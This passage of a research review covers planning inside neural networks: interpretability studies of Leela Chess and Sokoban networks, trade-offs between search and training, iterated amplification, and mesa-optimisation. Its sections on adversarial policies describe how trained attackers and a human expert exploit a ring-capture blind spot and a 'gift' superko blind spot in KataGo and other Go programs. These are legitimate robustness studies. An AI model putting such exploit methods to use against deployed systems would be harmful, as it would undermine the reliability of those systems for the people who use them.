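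One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often has a large weight for passing information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square. Jenner and colleagues tested it by *ablation* (switching off a component). When they set this weight to zero, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

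The network also seems to use what a piece could do from its future square. The results above don't establish this, because the network might mark h4 as important from some familiar pattern, without working out what a rook there would do. The evidence comes from 78 of Leela's heads, whose weights each follow the movements of a particular piece, so that a "rook head" links squares a rook's move apart. In puzzles with longer lines, Jenner and colleagues blocked the information leaving the follow-up's square, but only in the heads for the type of piece that would be standing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

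The last test used a *probe*, a small model trained to read a fact from a network's activations. Given the first move's landing square, the probe had to predict where the follow-up move would land. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The 92% is partly due to the choice of puzzles, since the network had solved all of them and the opponent had little choice of reply. The patching and ablation results matter more, because a probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds.

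The filters also skewed the sample towards sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece that just moved there. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

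### Longer lines and alternative moves

The follow-up is the third move of a line, counting each player's move separately. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) looked for the fifth and seventh moves in the same network. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in some kinds of puzzle and hardly any in others. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe found its square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network. Probes could identify the opponent's moves quite accurately, but patching the squares of those moves had little effect of its own.

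The results depended heavily on where the pieces landed. Look-ahead was easiest to detect when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, and the player then moved to a different square. Attention head L12H12 responds to this pattern at the start of a line, and again if it occurs two or four moves later. The same head therefore handles several stages of a line, which suggests a more general mechanism than a list of memorised tactics. This is a little like the reuse that Wentworth's argument from recursion predicts, but the head acts only once per forward pass, so it can't call itself to extend a line.

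Other components are more specialised. Head L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and head L12H17 matters more in lines that don't. In two of the four groups of three-move puzzles, patching any single head had little effect, so either the look-ahead in those puzzles is spread over many heads or there is less of it.

A search has to compare alternative lines, not just follow one. To test whether the network does this, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and clearly predicted how play would continue after either. The two lines also had to use different squares, and easy puzzles and checkmates were excluded. About 600 of roughly four million puzzles remained.

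With two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's follow-up move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. So the network processes two continuations in the same forward pass, and both affect its choice.

However, that isn't strong evidence that the network compares them. The network turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so anything that lowers B's score raises A's probability. If both start at 50% and B's score drops by 1, A rises to 73%, even if the network computed A's score independently of B. A better test would check whether damaging B's continuation changes A's score before the scores are converted to probabilities. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group Cruz plotted, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

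### Solutions that the final layer overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network with the *logit lens*, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They switched off everything the later layers would add and fed the result to the normal output stage, which gave move probabilities for each layer. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the ratings were 993 when stopping after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11, and 1,670 after layer 13, the next to last. The full network's rating was 2,268.

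The layers converge unevenly on an answer. In one puzzle, the solution is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. The input stage favours queen moves, and the first few layers favour captures. The knight sacrifice takes the lead at layer 6 with 27%, loses it to a queen check that gives away the queen at layers 9 and 10 and to a rook move at layer 12, and finishes with 88%. Over a large sample of ordinary positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking until about layer 12.

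Quite often, an earlier layer ranks the winning move first but the full network plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these positions "forgotten puzzles". Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved. About 87% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68% of them.

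In some forgotten puzzles, the right move may have ranked first at an intermediate layer only by chance, since there are many layers where this could happen. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles. In 86% of the puzzles suitable for the test, patching the follow-up move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. They then selected the puzzles that showed this effect and in which the winning move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 30% of these, compared with 10% for zeroing all the head's other weights. Zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head as well raised the 30% to 44%. These figures are lower bounds because information can take other routes, but they do not rule out that heuristics alone produced many of the intermediate solutions.

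In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chooses. Computing these two values takes additional passes through the network, with each move already on the board. In the original position, the value output puts the chance of winning at only 21.6% on average, compared with 63.0% for solved puzzles. The network as a whole therefore does not evaluate these positions as wins, even though some of its layers rank the winning move first. A player that tried both moves and compared the resulting positions using the same value output would nearly always choose correctly, so the policy output's single pass is not equivalent to that comparison.

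### Steering against safe play

To find out what the late layers add, Sandmann and colleagues used measures from an old version of the chess program Stockfish, such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change each measure. The late layers increasingly preferred moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried *steering*, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. The best setting, at layer 13, made the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. They selected it on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. On the forgotten puzzles, the same setting recovered 71.7%, far more than random directions did.

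This is good evidence that a preference for safe play overrides many solutions, but the 71.7% probably overstates how many the network had worked out. Sacrifices work far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a network that sacrifices more readily should do better on puzzles anyway. The same setting also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering at layer 2, near the start of the network, gave a more specific result. For the forgotten puzzles it recovered, about three quarters of the gain still appeared in the final layer, as one would expect if steering mainly weakens an override there.

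The network learned to imitate a search, which might itself have favoured the quiet moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that had generated the network's training data. The search gave the solution 93.1% of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4% of the puzzles. The training target would therefore have favoured the right move if these positions had come up in training, but they very probably never did.

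So the fault lies in the network's imitation of the search, as one would expect when training minimises an average error. The final layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play, and on solved puzzles its probabilities are nearly always closer to the search's than those of the layer before. In 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, however, they are further away. Caution is usually right, but the network is also cautious in some positions where its own look-ahead indicates that it shouldn't be.

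### A Sokoban network trained without search

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Solving a level requires planning routes for several boxes and pushing them in a workable order.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a recurrent network, called a DRC, that plays Sokoban levels with four boxes on an 8×8 grid. The network runs through its three layers three times before each action and carries its internal state over to the next action. It was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for its play but no examples of good moves, no simulator for trying out moves and no tree search.

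Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They first trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that a layer stores for that square. These probes did far better than ones given the board itself, so the network had evidently computed much of its future route. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

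To test whether the network follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network would normally take the short route. They then edited its activations, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

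| Layer edited | Player's route: probe pattern | Player's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns gave very uneven results, and any large disturbance can evidently divert the network sometimes. But the probe patterns did much better than the random ones in every layer.

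The plans also improve with more computation. When Bush and colleagues forced the player to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more runs through its layers, its plans predicted its later actions more and more accurately. During training, extra thinking time began to help the network solve more levels at about the same point as the probes began to find good plans.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less direct. In some levels, the network first marked an obvious but blocked route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues saw paths growing forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once, and likened this to a parallel search from both ends. These observations come from individual examples and don't establish how the network extends or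 abandons a path.

### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of this for another DRC network, trained on 10×10 levels. Each of its three layers stores 32 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move right.

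The network updates them with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new number from the numbers on and around it. A kernel applies the same rule everywhere on the board. A plan takes shape roughly as follows:

1. **Starting.** Some kernels detect boxes and targets, and mark a few squares leading away from each box and towards each target.
2. **Extending.** Plan-extension kernels lengthen these paths by a square or so at a time. In a "box right" channel, one kernel extends a path to the right from a box, and another extends a path to the left from a target. Weaker kernels pass a path from one direction's channel to another's, which produces a turn.
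3. **Stopping.** Walls, targets and other boundaries contribute negative numbers, which keep a path from running through them.
4. **Pruning.** If a path runs into an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative numbers back along it and erase it, so that a different route can take its place.
5. **Choosing.** If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

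In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. The network marked both routes at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

They also tested the path channels by repeatedly erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps, so that the network could use only what it recomputed from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due only to the number of channels erased. Directly editing the box channels made the network switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of cases.

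If the kernels build paths by extending them, stronger kernels should be able to sustain longer paths. In their most impressive test, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4. This let the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 levels. They also found the same kinds of kernel in four other separately trained networks. The explanation is still partial, since 21 of the channels have no clear interpretation.

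### Whether look-ahead needs a search to learn from

The Sokoban networks learned to represent, extend and discard plans without ever being trained on the output of a search. Their method doesn't resemble Monte Carlo tree search, since it builds paths backwards from the targets as well as forwards.

Sokoban suits internal planning unusually well. Its levels vary widely, and a wrong push may cause failure many moves later, so simple rules of thumb are of limited use. The architecture also helps, because a recurrent network can reuse one plan-extension kernel, and its channels provide a map on which to represent a path. Recurrence may not be essential, though, because Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feed-forward Sokoban network.

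This evidence doesn't show how much of Leela's look-ahead comes from training on search output, because the studies of Leela examined only networks trained that way. Researchers could test this by training the same architecture twice on the same games, once to match the search's visit counts and once using only the game outcomes, and then repeating the patching tests on both networks.

### Look-ahead, search and heuristics

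Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires an internal search and an explicit objective, and the chess and Sokoban networks meet different parts of it.

| Ingredient | Leela's network | Sokoban networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future moves that affect the present choice | Yes, in tactical puzzles | Yes |
| More than one candidate line at once | Yes, in a few hundred selected puzzles | Yes, as competing routes |
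| A way to discard lines that fail | Not found | Yes, pruning |
| An explicit score that decides between lines | Not found | In part |

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work answers "in the affirmative" whether mesa-optimisers that act as agents exist. They compare the numbers in the path channels to a learned value function, since targets strengthen a path, obstacles weaken it, and the network picks the stronger path. Their case is reasonable, but the score is crude. The training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step, yet the path channels don't track a path's length. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The preference for short routes therefore comes from timing, and the network doesn't compute each route's length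 or total penalty and compare them. Whether that counts as an explicit objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but only weak evidence that it searches. Leela scores every legal move and picks the highest, but any network that chooses between options does the same, including an image classifier. A search would also have to derive those scores by evaluating the positions the moves lead to. The forgotten puzzles are evidence against Leela generally choosing moves this way, because its choice so often contradicts its own evaluation of the resulting positions.

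There is also plenty of evidence that the networks rely heavily on heuristics. The middle layers move from captures to checks to quiet manoeuvres, much as a player might try a series of rules of thumb. Some heads matter mainly for checkmates. The strength of the look-ahead depends on whether the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, which makes no difference to an ordinary search. The final layer can override a correct calculation with a general preference for safety. This evidence fits the intermediate view in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, of many heuristics combined with fragments of search, better than it fits either extreme.

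The puzzle sets show only what Leela can do in sharp positions with nearly forced lines, and nobody has measured how often it looks ahead in an ordinary middlegame. Success at a task also doesn't show which method a network used. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that the small language model Gemma-2-2B completes a rhyming couplet without planning the rhyme, whereas earlier researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the rhyme in advance.

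The depth of Leela's look-ahead is consistent with the earlier estimate that a 15-layer network has room for only a few selected lines. The experiments found a clear follow-up move, a fifth move in some puzzles, faint signs of a seventh, and sometimes a second line alongside the first.

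## How strong the network is without search, and what search fails to correct

Games offer another way to test these views. If the network stores well what search has found, it should lose little strength when it plays without search. If search corrects the network's errors, they should disappear as the search gets longer. Researchers have measured both, and the results are quite different in ordinary and unusual positions.

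### Ratings with and without search

DeepMind entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which played its most probable move without search, in a tournament with the full player and several older programs. Silver and colleagues rate the full player at 5,185 and the raw network at 3,055. By the Elo formula, a player 2,130 points behind should win about one game in 200,000. The formula is unreliable at such extremes, but search clearly makes the player much stronger. The raw network was still strong, rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. At that gap, the raw network should win about 37% of their games.

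But the gap overstates how badly the network imitated its training target, because the full player had five seconds per move in the tournament, more than twelve times as long as the searches the network learned from.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) compared chess programs in a tournament with 400 games between each pair. It also tested them on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right. The chess ratings below aren't on the same scale as the Go ratings.

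| Player | AlphaZero: rating | AlphaZero: puzzles | Leela: rating | Leela: puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy output only | 1,777 | 56.1% | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Value output only | 1,992 | 82.0% | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Full player, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Against the full player, the policy output alone would score about 2% for AlphaZero and 4% for Leela.

The value-only player tries every legal move and picks the one that leads to the worst position for the opponent. This is a search one move deep, with about 30 calls to the network, although Ruoss and colleagues class it as playing without search. It eliminates around 60% of the policy's puzzle failures. This fits Sandmann and colleagues' finding that Leela's value output often rates a winning move highly when its policy output ranks that move low. Part of what the full search adds is therefore information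 the network already has but doesn't use when it picks a move in one pass.

### Chess networks that play without a tree

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network of their own to imitate Stockfish, which uses a different kind of tree search. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, and collected 15.3 billion move values. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these values, and a simple program played the move with the highest predicted value.

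This player reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The player also had a little help from search in overwhelmingly won positions, where it would otherwise sometimes switch aimlessly between winning plans. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, it consulted Stockfish to choose between them.

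In the tournament, the network was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training values, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against that version. So even a large network trained on billions of examples stored the search's results only approximately. Making a smaller version deeper, with the same number of parameters, raised its puzzle score from 79.5% at 8 layers to 81.3% at 16, but at 32 layers the score returned to 79.5%. If extra layers had allowed the network to search further ahead, one might have expected the score to keep rising.

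Leela's newer networks are stronger for their size. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, the 15-layer BT4, plays at grandmaster level from its policy output alone. The paper also reports that BT4 won all five games against a human rated above 2100, but this is weaker evidence of grandmaster strength, because grandmasters are usually rated above 2500.

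A network can also learn to judge positions that are hard for search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report by the Leela team, includes a position in which one side can draw only by setting up a fortress, a defence that the opponent can't ever break through. The team's largest network finds the one drawing move and evaluates the position as a draw. A search would have to follow many long, fruitless attacks to reach the same conclusion.

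### Exchanging search for training

More training can replace some of the search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, Jones varied the search at play time from 1 to 512 positions and compared the resulting ratings. Training with ten times as much computation could make up for using about 15 times less at play time, down to the limit of a single-position search. At that rate, cutting computation at play time by a factor of 64 would take about 34 times as much training.

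The training budget is much larger than the search budget because, as Jones explains, a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

The exchange rate held steady over the range Jones tested, with no sign of a skill that only search could supply. But 9×9 Hex is a small game, and the best of these players matched a program that plays it perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also grows predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are small too. In Go or chess, the rate could be much less favourable.

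### Three uses of search

Programs like MuZero use search to compute training targets, to choose moves in the games they learn from, and to choose moves in the final test. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated these uses on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, Atari games and simulated robots. In the table, a random player scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

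| Where the program used a full search | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere (training targets looked one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Moves in training games | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and moves in the final test | 100% |

Roughly four fifths of the improvement came from search during training. Search provided better training targets and chose better moves in the training games, which took the program into situations it wouldn't otherwise have reached. After training, the network performed nearly as well without search on most tasks. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task that involves swinging up a jointed arm, where search remained crucial in the final test.

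Training with search trees only two steps deep still produced reasonably strong networks, even in Sokoban and Go. This gives some support for treating the network as a cache of many small searches.

Longer searches in the final test were often useless or harmful. With 625 simulations, many more than were used in training, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than at the usual setting. Errors in MuZero's learned model of the game may explain part of this. But replacing the model with the real simulator raised scores by only about two points over the usual setting, so the model's errors weren't the only limit.

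Hamrick and colleagues found another one by replacing the usual tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn whatever its prior. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try all five actions once, and the program then picks the action with the highest value. It did much worse than the policy output alone. Their explanation is that the network's values are least reliable for actions it would rarely take, which breadth-first search tries anyway. Following the priors therefore saves an ordinary search time and also helps it avoid the network's worst value errors. In chess, the same kind of one-step choice beat the policy, so the problem evidently varies between games.

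Search also did little to help the program with new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained it on 5, 10 or 100 mazes from a simplified *Ms. Pac-Man*, then tested it on mazes of a different kind. Searching with the exact simulator improved its scores, especially when it had trained on few mazes, but the scores levelled off far below what direct training on the new mazes would have achieved, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

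A program that plays well can also have weaknesses in positions that rarely come up. Lin (2024), in *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, tested an AlphaZero program on four-in-a-row, a game that psychologists use to study human planning. The program played well but failed 93% of a set of puzzles. Adding a value function modelled on human play improved its accuracy by 15%. Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) report a failure rate of 45% in another version of the study, so the size of the weakness is uncertain, but both versions found that the program played well despite it.

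### A losing strategy that beats KataGo

None of these tests involved an opponent looking for the network's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained such an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does, and without search its network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

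The attacking program, or adversary, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It used its own tree search, in which KataGo's network predicted KataGo's replies. The team could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. The first adversary won almost every game against KataGo without search, but it did so through a scoring technicality, because KataGo passed too early and the adversary then passed to end the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule against early passes and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary found a much more serious weakness.

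In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's own, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could still save the ring, for instance by capturing some of the surrounding stones in time, but it plays elsewhere. It typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring. KataGo usually can't recover from losing so many stones.

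A human player can easily learn to spot the danger. The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor player that loses even to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Ratings can't represent this, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats stronger opponents will also beat weaker ones.

### How much search it takes

The next table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo's search increased. A "visit" is KataGo's name for a simulation.

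| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two figures come from small samples, and the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, it is clear that search helps but doesn't solve the problem.

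This is a severe case of the difficulty with limited search. The error shows only when the capture is near, and the network is unlikely to give a high prior to moves that would save a ring it evaluates as safe.

gwern's argument that a long enough search washes out the network's errors is about the limit, and these results don't contradict it. In practice, the limit is very far away. If the odds of an adversary win kept falling at the average rate between 4,096 and ten million visits, the adversary would still win half its games at about 160 million visits. It would take around 10¹⁴ to bring its wins down to 1%, or more than a thousand years per move on the same hardware. That is a rough extrapolation from noisy figures, but no plausible correction would make such a search practical.

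The results support Turner's view that the network's evaluation largely determines what the full player does. They don't suggest that KataGo pursues some goal other than winning. It has no general preference for losing rings, and it plays the moves that its search mistakenly rates as most likely to win.

### The same mistake in other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win no games against these programs.

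Human players can adapt the method better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it by studying the adversary's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs with the same weakness.

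AlphaZero is probably vulnerable to some attack too. Wang and colleagues cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained an opponent against a private copy of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games against the network without search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 visits.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with threatened rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits per move. After more training against the repaired versions, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

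Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had more than doubled by then. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, training each new version of KataGo against the latest adversary. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can connect distant points directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points, learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test fails for larger groups.

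Each defence failed against a newly trained adversary that used some form of ring.

| Defended program | Its search per move | Won by the new adversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play by the December 2023 network at 64 visits. The defences made attacks take more compute, and defending against any one fixed adversary took little. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, the win rate of the adversary that beat the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo increased its search to 65,536 visits. The nine-round defence also held up against one separately trained adversary, which won 81% of games at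 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. But the defended programs had learned about particular rings, not rings in general. Tseng and colleagues say the differences between the rings are subtle to a human and don't make the rings harder to defend against.

### A shared error and a random draw

The vision transformer fails too, so convolutions aren't the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate.

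KataGo's developer, in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, also pointed to self-play as a cause. Threatened rings are rare in self-play, so the network trains on too few to learn them well, and what it learns from other fights between groups doesn't carry over. Rings also vary in size, the empty space they enclose and the state of the stones inside and outside. A particular adversary probably finds one or two exploitable kinds more or less by accident, then specialises in them.

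If training picked uniformly at random from all the functions that fit the self-play games, separately trained programs would make unrelated mistakes about rings. An attacker might still find something to exploit in each program, because it needs only one kind of ring that the program overrates. Whether an attack transfers between programs is therefore a better test of random selection than whether attacks exist. The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits, although the two networks had different architectures and were trained on separate games. This counts against a purely random selection.

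The simplest test of group safety that works in normal games may fail for groups that form a ring. If training favours simple functions, most programs would learn that test and share the weakness. The details seem to vary, even within one training run. An attack that worked on an early version of KataGo had little success against later ones, and Wang and colleagues suggest that each version has its own weaknesses.

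### What the failures say about internal search

The ring mistake is weak evidence that the raw network only matches patterns rather than searching internally, because KataGo makes the same mistake even when it searches with ten million visits.

Tseng and colleagues also found a more informative weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the superko rule, which forbids recreating an earlier board position, makes that move illegal. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it did much worse than the ring attacks against longer searches.

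KataGo's developer describes the gift as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, shared by the policy and value outputs. That would explain why search corrects it more easily, since the search applies the real rules and soon reaches the forbidden move. The network receives the superko rule as an input, but its predictions stayed the same when the developer changed that input in these positions. Similar shapes are common in normal games, where the rule almost never matters. A network that checked the next few moves against the rules would change its predictions, so in these positions at least, KataGo's network seems to evaluate by shape.

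## The same training loop with people, proofs and language models

The loop can work without a game, but it needs a procedure that turns many calls to a network into a better decision than one call gives, and a way to train the network on that decision. Researchers have proposed or built versions in which the procedure is a person with many assistants, a search for formal proofs, or a language model that samples many answers to one question. These versions differ most in how they check whether the result is right, which in Go follows from the rules.

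### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the version of this training loop that uses a person. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), written the same month DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, matches the parts of the two systems roughly as follows.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast network | Move probabilities and a value | A "weak" policy that predicts what the whole system will decide |
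| Improvement operator | Tree search with 1,600 simulations | Many calls to the weak policy, organised by a person |
| Training | Imitate the search | Imitate the decisions of the person and assistants together |
| Check on the result | The rules of Go | The person's judgement |

Suppose a network being trained as a personal assistant can already handle small tasks about as well as a human. A person asks one copy to find a time for a weekly meeting and another to check the budget, then combines the answers into a plan. A new network learns from such plans to produce them in one go, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new network.

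If imitation were perfect, the number of people the network imitates would grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Suppose the person consults two copies of the network each time, and the first copies are useless. The first trained network then imitates one person, the second imitates a person with two such helpers, and the nth imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After ten rounds, the network would imitate 1,023 people, each working on a small piece of the question.

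Christiano wants this because ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's loop instead moves towards a policy that its improvement operator leaves unchanged. If an operator made a system more capable without changing its aims, repeating it could produce a very capable system with the same aims. Christiano thinks tree search for a simple goal in the real world would change a system's aims, but letting a well-meaning system think for longer might preserve them.

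### Where the comparison with Go fails

A simulated game of Go ends with a winner even if both sides play at random, and this ties the value estimates to actual results. Deliberation doesn't end in a result that can check it, so a person who combines two wrong answers into a plausible plan gets no signal that anything is wrong.

In the online discussion of Christiano's essay, one commenter suggested that the process is grounded because a person answers without help at the lowest level. Someone replied that this holds when collecting training data but not during amplification, since a game of Go still produces a winner after bad moves and reasoning produces nothing comparable. Another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable.

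Small imitation errors can compound over rounds of training. As a rough example, suppose each question splits into two smaller ones, imitation spoils 1% of answers, and a single wrong sub-answer makes the whole answer wrong. The network from round n is then right with probability 0.99^(2ⁿ − 1), which is 99% after one round, 28% after seven and almost zero after ten. If the person notices and corrects 60% of the wrong sub-answers, the error rate levels off at about 5%. Imitation can therefore be imperfect, but with two sub-questions the person has to catch more than half of the errors to keep them from compounding.

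The comparison also hides the difference between aims and skill, because people judge Go programs only by how often they win. Even in Go, a program that is trying to win but loses to beginners has the right aim and little skill. A program that runs a deep tree search on arbitrary position values would be very skilled at reaching the positions it rates highly, whoever wins.

AlphaGo Zero has a mild form of this fault whenever its network overrates a bad position, though further self-play with search usually corrects it. Search tends to improve both aim and skill, and the program gets better because these gains exceed the small losses from imitation. Iterated amplification needs the same balance, with the person making up for what imitation loses. Self-play can still leave errors uncorrected, as when KataGo kept failing to see that ring-shaped groups of stones were in danger, in positions that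 self-play rarely reached.

### Whether safe imitation can compete

Christiano, Wei Dai and a commenter called Ofer discussed the imitation step at length. They started from the premise that supervised learning isn't safe in general, because a network that matches the expert's decisions in training may behave quite differently elsewhere. Possible remedies include adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make the network misbehave, formal verification, and tools for inspecting the network's internals.

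The main objection was that a developer who accepts only networks that pass such tests chooses from a smaller set, and will probably fall behind competitors who take the strongest network available. One participant estimated that if an unrestricted system would take X years to build, there was a 5% chance that a system trained by safe imitation would take at most 2X years, a 30% chance that it would take at most 10X, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100X. This estimate assumed that the imitation step is only supervised learning made safe. A broader version of the scheme might do better.

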